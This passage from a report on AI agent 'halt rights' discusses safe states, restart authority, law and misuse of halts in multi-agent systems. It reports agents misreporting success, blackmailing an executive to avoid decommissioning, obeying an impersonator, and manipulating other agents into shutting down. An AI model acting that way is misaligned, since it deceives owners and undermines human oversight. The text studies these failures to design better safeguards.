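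A safe state should therefore not depend on anything continuing to run. Removing the scheduled deletion and the permission to delete would be much safer than repeatedly blocking the deletion.

In response to the disaster, Transport Canada ordered railways to protect unattended locomotives from intruders and to remove the handle that sets their direction. It also prohibited leaving locomotives unattended on a main track when they are coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The equivalent for a harness is to check the stopped system against a written list (no scheduled jobs, open connections or incomplete batches) and to repeat the check throughout the halt.

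### Keeping the evidence and reaching a person

Cutting power to a server can destroy or corrupt its logs, so before shutting down any machine, the harness should copy its logs to storage that no component can alter. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, messages, intermediate results and relevant context, under an identity that distinguishes it from other copies of the same model. Recording has to start when the run does, because a log that begins at the halt would omit the cause. In the migration, the harness should also save the settings file exactly as the worker read it, because somebody may hurriedly correct the address before the engineer sees the error.

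Whoever calls a halt also needs a response. On current British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but doesn't apply the brakes, so that the train can reach a platform where people can get out. In 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw no sign that anyone had received it, and they couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out between the carriages onto the track. Investigators found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response".

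A worker that gets no reply to its halt might call the halt again, or try to remove the danger on its own by editing the settings file. The harness should confirm that it has received the halt, report what has stopped and tell the worker to leave everything as it is.

The person on call needs to know who called the halt, what evidence the caller gave, which work has stopped and which actions are irreversible. According to Axios, OpenAI adopted a procedure after the Hugging Face attack that requires staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

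But a deletion might take only seconds, so thirty minutes is far too long to wait. A harness can block the dangerous action first, then give the person half an hour to decide whether to allow it. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

### Who may restart, and on what evidence

Neither the planner nor the worker that called the halt should be able to lift it. A planner with restart authority could undo any halt, which would make every binding halt advisory. The worker may have correctly reported a hazard and still be unable to judge whether it has been fixed. Restart authority should belong to a named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

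Aviation has the most developed practice for deciding when to resume. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited further flights of Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the model's second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing, because an aircraft in flight must land to reach a safe state. The FAA lifted the prohibition twenty months later, once it had specified the corrections, including new software, that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Pilots also needed new training.

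The FAA had followed the same pattern in 2013, when it grounded Boeing's 787 after two lithium-ion battery incidents. Airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Both orders required proof that the airlines had removed the risk. Perez notes that neither set a date for the return to service or required an accident investigation to be completed first.

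That is a good standard for AI systems because it separates the cause of the problem from the question of whether work can safely continue. Before the engineer restarts the migration, she needs to see the corrected setting and then a dry run, in which the deletion program reports which database it would erase without erasing anything. She also needs to check the batches that were open when the halt arrived. She can find out who typed the wrong address after the restart. If she finds that the address was right, she can lift the halt immediately and record why it was a false alarm.

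She can also restart in stages. Copying can resume as soon as she has checked the open batches, while deletion stays blocked until after the dry run. Access to two Anthropic models also returned in stages after a U.S. government order in June 2026 led the company to withdraw them. Anthropic first trained a classifier, a model that screens requests, to block the method of evading safeguards that had prompted the order.

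The components' memories also need attention. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents then took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

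So correcting the settings file may not be enough if the planner still has its old summary, in which everything is fine. The engineer should remove any shared notes that contain the old address and start the affected components fresh, with a short statement of what went wrong and what has changed.

When the potential harm is severe, the person who approves the restart shouldn't be the one responsible for finishing on time. Boeing had strong reasons to want its aircraft flying again, but the FAA made the decision. The company running the migration could similarly require an engineer outside the project to approve the deletion before anyone releases it.

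If nobody responds to a halt, the harness should never treat the silence as permission to restart. British railways once used small explosive charges on the track to warn drivers of an obstruction ahead. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez consulted, a driver who heard one and then received no further signal likewise had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

If the engineer doesn't respond to a component's halt, it is better to alert a second person, and then a third, than to let the halt expire. An expiry date would let the deletion go ahead just because the engineer was asleep. Perez recommends expiry dates for emergency orders that a government issues against AI infrastructure, but their purpose is to keep officials from leaving businesses closed without a fresh justification.

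A company should test its halts, safe states and restarts before it needs them. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as missing sub-agents and delayed replies, to see whether a system stops them from spreading. A useful drill for the migration would be to halt a copying worker at record 400, change one customer's address, restart the work and check which address ends up in the new database.

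### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule about stopping AI. It applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which an ordinary database migration probably isn't. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in this ability. The deployer, the company that uses the system, must assign the overseers. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

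The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order a halt, what evidence is enough, which steps come first, what records to keep or who may restart the system. No public authority can press the stop button. The article gives people the ability to halt a system, so it doesn't require a halt right for components, but its wording doesn't prevent a company from adding one.

Under the Act, a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, generally becomes the provider and takes on the legal duty, even if the original firm still runs the underlying model. The new provider may then be less able to stop the system than the original firm.

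Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement for some kind of stop in only seven. Apart from the EU's, only a South Korean and a Vietnamese law cover systems already in operation. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. In Vietnam, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can order a suspension or recall themselves. A 2026 Chinese measure on human-like AI services goes a little further on evidence by requiring a provider that restricts or stops its service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records.

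The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. It would also require them to preserve the model and its operating records. The bill, which Congress has not passed, doesn't specify the order of these measures.

The Australian report is more practical than any of these laws, though it has no legal force and doesn't commit the government to anything. Besides the controls on sub-agents and permissions, Reid and colleagues recommend giving human reviewers the authority to pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, reverse actions that are not yet final and switch to manual operation. They also point out that no single organisation can control the whole system once several organisations' agents work together.

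Perez therefore argues for a plan, agreed before the system goes into use, that binds every party needed to stop it. If a cloud company hosts the new customer database, the plan would have to name the person there who can close the connections at any hour.

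## Misuse of a halt right by outsiders and by components

Any power to stop a system can be misused. British railways have had to give passengers a way to raise an alarm since 1868, and some train operators count how often people misuse it.

### Hoax alarms and hidden buttons

Passengers on Greater Anglia, a train operator in eastern England, set off the emergency alarm without good reason 219 times in 2018. According to the Gazette (2019), a local newspaper, these alarms caused around 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of nearly 19 minutes each. Passengers who misuse the alarm can be fined up to £1,000.

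Perez calls the 219 activations malicious, but the operator's head of safety told the Gazette that people had recently pulled the alarm after falling asleep and missing their stop. The Guildford Dragon reports 176 incorrect uses at South Western Railway, including one by an anxious passenger and one by a passenger who had left luggage on a platform. Greater Anglia had 89 alarms over about five months of 2021. According to the East Anglian Daily Times, it classed most of them as malicious, but 13% came from passengers who wanted help.

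Fines are a poor response to passengers who pull the emergency alarm because they are frightened and can't find any staff. In BBC News' *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*, rail users blamed crowded trains and a lack of help for disabled people. A separate way to ask for help would probably prevent some of these stops without discouraging anyone who sees a fire from pulling the alarm. An AI worker that is stuck also needs a way to ask for help, so the harness should let it do so without stopping any work.

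British railways have also changed what the alarm does. The 1868 law required only a way for passengers to communicate with the crew. By 1933 passengers had a handle that stopped the train, marked with a £5 penalty for improper use. On current trains the alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Under a standard published by BSI, the British standards body, the train also stops automatically if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm. Not every train worked this way in 2021, when the East Anglian Daily Times wrote that a Greater Anglia driver had to stop and find out what was happening.

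Escalator operators have to decide how visible to make the stop button. Washington's transit authority, WMATA, at first didn't publicise its buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. WMATA now tells riders to press the button in an emergency. Pressing it sounds an alarm, and the signs warn against misuse.

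A maintenance worker quoted by LA Metro (2008) watched on security cameras while children shut down every escalator in a station as a prank. He and a colleague then had to restart them. An emergency stop is also more abrupt than an ordinary one and can injure riders. Perez adds that it may be impossible to find out who pressed the button, since anyone can.

After the man caught in the Somerville escalator in February 2026 died, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that on July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and a fellow rider pressed the button. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June incident in which passers-by stopped an escalator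 and the trapped person was unhurt. These two rescues are weak evidence that the campaign worked, since news of the death may have alerted people just as much. A full comparison would also need a count of prank stops before and after the campaign.

The choice is easier for AI components because the harness records which component called each halt. A company can therefore tell every component about the halt tool and still trace its misuse.

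### Halts that outsiders cause

An outsider may want to stop a system to disrupt it or to make it easier to tamper with. In September 2017, outsiders immobilised an Auckland passenger train at a station and tagged it with graffiti, according to *Unauthorised immobilisation of passenger train, at Baldwin Avenue Station, Avondale* (2019), a report by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission.

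The best evidence on AI agents comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In this two-week experiment, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, storage and email account, and talked to people on the chat service Discord. An agent's owner had administrative control over it, but other people could also send it messages. Most of the problems described below involved Ash, an agent built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

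One researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner and complied with requests to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

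Ash could check an identity in one conversation and fail to do so in the next because the check depended on what was in the model's context. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. When someone requests a halt, ordinary code in the harness should compare the requester's ID with the owner's, so that the check doesn't depend on a model's context.

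Authentication would not have helped in another case, because Alex was who she or he claimed to be and had a genuine complaint. Ash had published a document naming six researchers, including Alex, without their consent. Alex confronted Ash and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash offered to redact the name, then deleted the researchers' details from its memory files, and finally agreed to leave the server and refused to serve other users. It had no way to enforce its own withdrawal, so it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding and then replied to the next person who wrote. The withdrawal ended when the real Chris told Ash that the server was its own, and Ash agreed to stay.

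The owner kept restart authority, so he could undo that halt with a single message. But he had to notice it first, and by then Ash had spent over an hour committing itself to leave.

The third case comes closest to the abuse of a halt right. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added a rule for a special day on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. When reminded of the day, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the document with other agents without being asked.

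Ash had to rely on persuasion because it couldn't stop the other agents directly. With a binding halt right over them, it could have stopped them all at once. The harness would have correctly authenticated the call as coming from Ash, but authentication can't identify the person who gave a component the idea of calling a halt.

These cases show what can happen but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and a single success is enough to prove that one exists. They also report failed attempts, including a manipulation attempt that agents rejected.

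A larger system gives an outsider more chances to trigger a halt. Suppose all twenty components in the database migration read the same planted document, and each has an independent 5% chance of believing it and calling a halt. The chance of at least one halt call is 64%. A quorum of two would cut the chance of a halt to 26%, though the quorum would help much less if the components were copies of one model. Narrow scopes help in either case. If a copying worker can halt only the deletion and its own batch, an outsider who fools it can't stop the reviewer or the other seventeen workers.

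### Halts that serve the component

A component might also call a halt for its own ends: to escape a hard job, to block a plan it disagrees with, or to hold up the work until somebody gives it wider permissions. The evidence for each is indirect and varies in strength.

Models sometimes take improper shortcuts to save effort. Perez cites *The Shadow Self* (Chen et al., 2026), a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks. Models misbehaved in 26.0% of the cases that tested whether they would minimise effort, compared with 15.8% of those that tested whether they would resist being shut down. Developers therefore have at least as much reason to watch for improper shortcuts as for resistance to shutdown.

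A halt is a poor way for a component to avoid work, because it brings a person to investigate. The component can instead report unfinished work as done. Hayashi's workers, for whatever reason, reported finishing without producing any code, and Shapira and colleagues also found agents that reported success when the system's state showed otherwise. Halting to avoid work becomes more likely if the harness checks claims of success strictly but accepts every halt without question.

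The HOLD and STOP messages in the Hugging Face attack are some evidence that agents call halts to favour their own plans, although many of the messages were reasonable coordination. If the messages had been binding, an agent that wanted to protect its own experiment could have stopped everyone else's.

Bargaining is the most speculative of the three. In an Anthropic study that Perez describes, leading models acted as employees of a simulated company that planned to decommission them. They blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The models had no halt right, and the researchers had designed the situation to put them under pressure, so the study shows only that a model may use leverage when it has some. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has also proved that agents meeting some modest-sounding conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing their shutdown button,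 or try to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

The simplest protection is to make sure the caller gains nothing from a halt. A person decides whether to restart the work and doesn't negotiate with the component. If the warning was false, the original plan stands, and the job goes back to the same component or a fresh copy of it. A component with a real warning loses nothing under this rule, because the only purpose of its halt was to get the hazard removed.

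A company can also test for self-serving halts. It could give workers identical, safe files and make the assigned job easy for half of them and very hard for the rest. If the workers with hard jobs call many more halts, the extra halts are due to the job rather than the files. Those workers might be trying to escape the work, or they might be mistaking their own difficulty for danger. Their written reasoning could help distinguish the two, although it is not always reliable.

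### What training can teach a component about halts

A component can learn to misuse halts without any outside influence or hidden motive. In reinforcement learning, a program receives points for its actions and gradually comes to prefer those that earn more. Interruptions can distort those points. According to Perez's summary of *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, a learner that people repeatedly interrupt may learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and developers can make only some learning methods safe against this.

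Suppose a worker can copy records by a fast route that earns 10 points when finished or a slow route that earns 6. Engineers halt half of the fast runs midway for reasons unrelated to the worker, and a halted run earns nothing, so the fast route averages 5 points. A worker that learns from its average score will switch to the slow route, although the fast one would earn more if nobody interfered.

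Two standard methods treat this case differently. Both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total points to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and both correct the estimate after every step by moving it towards a target. In a method called Sarsa, the target is

*r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the points just earned, *s*′ is the next situation and *a*′ is whatever action actually came next, including a forced stop. At the midpoint, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Each happens half the time, so Sarsa values the fast route at 5. In Q-learning, the target is

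*r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*), over all actions *a* available in *s*′

The best available action at the midpoint is to continue, so Q-learning values the fast route at 10 even if the engineers often halt it. The engineers have to let some runs finish, or the worker can't learn what finishing is worth.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though no interruptions were coming. Q-learning has this property, and Sarsa can be modified to have it. But if the engineers had halted the fast route because it corrupts records, a safely interruptible worker would learn nothing from their halts. It would go on preferring that route unless the points reflected the corruption.

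A component with a halt right can choose to halt the run, which creates a further difficulty. If a halted run gets full marks, a component trained with Q-learning will learn to halt as readily as it learns any other rewarded action. Safe interruptibility concerns stops imposed from outside, so it can't prevent this.

When one component calls a halt, however, it is an outside interruption to the others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues studied systems with several learners in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They require that interruptions leave every learner able to keep trying all its actions and don't change how it updates its estimates. They found conditions that guarantee this when each learner can observe what all the others do. The same conditions are not enough when each learner observes only its own actions, because it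 then can't tell a partner's interruption from an ordinary result of its own choice. The remedy is to signal every interruption to all the learners, so they can discard what they observed during it.

In the migration, runs might go more smoothly when the planner gives the settings file to a worker that never calls halts. A planner that trains on its own results could then learn to avoid the most vigilant workers, even without a goal of silencing them. The harness, not the planner, should therefore decide which components see the settings file.

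These theorems cover simple learners that keep an estimate for every situation and action. Developers usually train language models by scoring whole replies or whole runs, which is closer to learning from the average. In the earlier example, where any component could halt the migration, the workers stopped 84 of 100 hazardous runs. Leaving halted runs out of the training data, much as El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, would therefore remove most of the examples from which a model could learn what a hazard looks like. Keeping those runs and scoring only what each component did before the halt would be better.

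### What each safeguard costs in missed halts

Components are easy to authenticate because the harness already tracks which one sent each message. But requiring authentication can exclude people outside the system who have seen something important. Perez gives the example of an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. In the migration, a customer might log in and see somebody else's address, which is a real hazard, but she would have no right to halt anything. The company could respond to her report by delaying the next batch for a few minutes to run a short check, and accept wider halts only from callers it can authenticate.

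Asking callers for their reasons filters out a lot of misuse. London Fire Brigade (2020) reports that in 2019 its control staff challenged 2,346 emergency calls and sent no fire engine to them. Crews went out to another 1,163 calls that turned out to be malicious. The Brigade says the challenges saved almost £800,000, or about £340 a call, but it gives no figure for genuine emergencies that staff turned away by mistake. Wrongly refusing a single call about a house fire could outweigh the savings from many challenged calls. A harness can avoid this trade-off by blocking the dangerous action first and asking for the reason afterwards.

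Whoever reviews a component's reason for halting should check the evidence, not judge how well the reason is argued. A component may explain itself fluently when an outsider has misled it, or badly when it has found a real error such as a wrong database address.

A rate limit on halts can block real warnings as well as false ones. If the company spreads its 100,000 migrations over a year, it runs about 274 a day, and a worker that makes one false call in 200 runs will make about 1.4 a day. If the harness accepts only one halt a day from each worker, it would remove about 45% of the false calls. But when a hazard appears at a random time of day, each worker that could report it has a 45% chance of having already used its halt. The five workers able to see the deletion hazard would then stop about 57 hazards in 100, down from 83.

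An attacker could exploit the daily limit on halts by provoking a false halt to use it up, then doing the real damage later that day. A better rule reduces the effect of repeated calls without ignoring them. After a worker's first halt of the day, each later call could pause only the action it names while the harness runs a short check.

Expiry times limit the harm a malicious halt can do when nobody is available to lift it. If a halt stops both the copying and the deletion of records, letting all of it expire would release the deletion too, but the company can let only the less dangerous part expire. After an hour without an answer, copying could resume while deletion stayed blocked until a person had looked at it. This works only if the hazard doesn't also affect the copying, so if a worker reports garbled records, the halt should not expire.

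Outside review protects against both managers who dismiss inconvenient halts and components that call dishonest ones. But if all halted work has to wait for a reviewer from another department, each false halt causes a longer delay, and the company will be tempted to take away the right to halt. The engineer on duty could therefore lift ordinary halts, and the outside reviewer could later examine a random sample of them, along with every halt from a component that calls unusually many. Only the most dangerous restarts, such as the deletion, would need the reviewer's approval beforehand.

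Human workplaces often promise not to punish honest mistakes, and some labour laws punish only bad faith. The equivalent for a model is the score it receives in training. Suppose a disaster does as much harm as *L* false halts, and a worker thinks there is a probability *h* that it has found a hazard. The expected harm of staying silent is *hL*, and that of halting is 1 − *h*, so the worker should halt if

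*h* > 1 / (*L* + 1)

If *L* is 99, the worker should halt whenever it estimates the chance of a real hazard at more than 1%. At that level of suspicion, halting is the right decision every time, even though 99 of every 100 halts will be false. If developers instead add one point for a correct halt and subtract one for a false halt, the worker will learn to halt only when it is more than 50% sure. It would then let the deletion proceed even when it estimated a 20% chance that the address was wrong.

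Developers should keep a small penalty for false halts, in this example one ninety-ninth of the penalty for a missed hazard. Without any penalty, a person who stops a job without cause still has to face annoyed colleagues, but training would give a model no reason to avoid halting every run.
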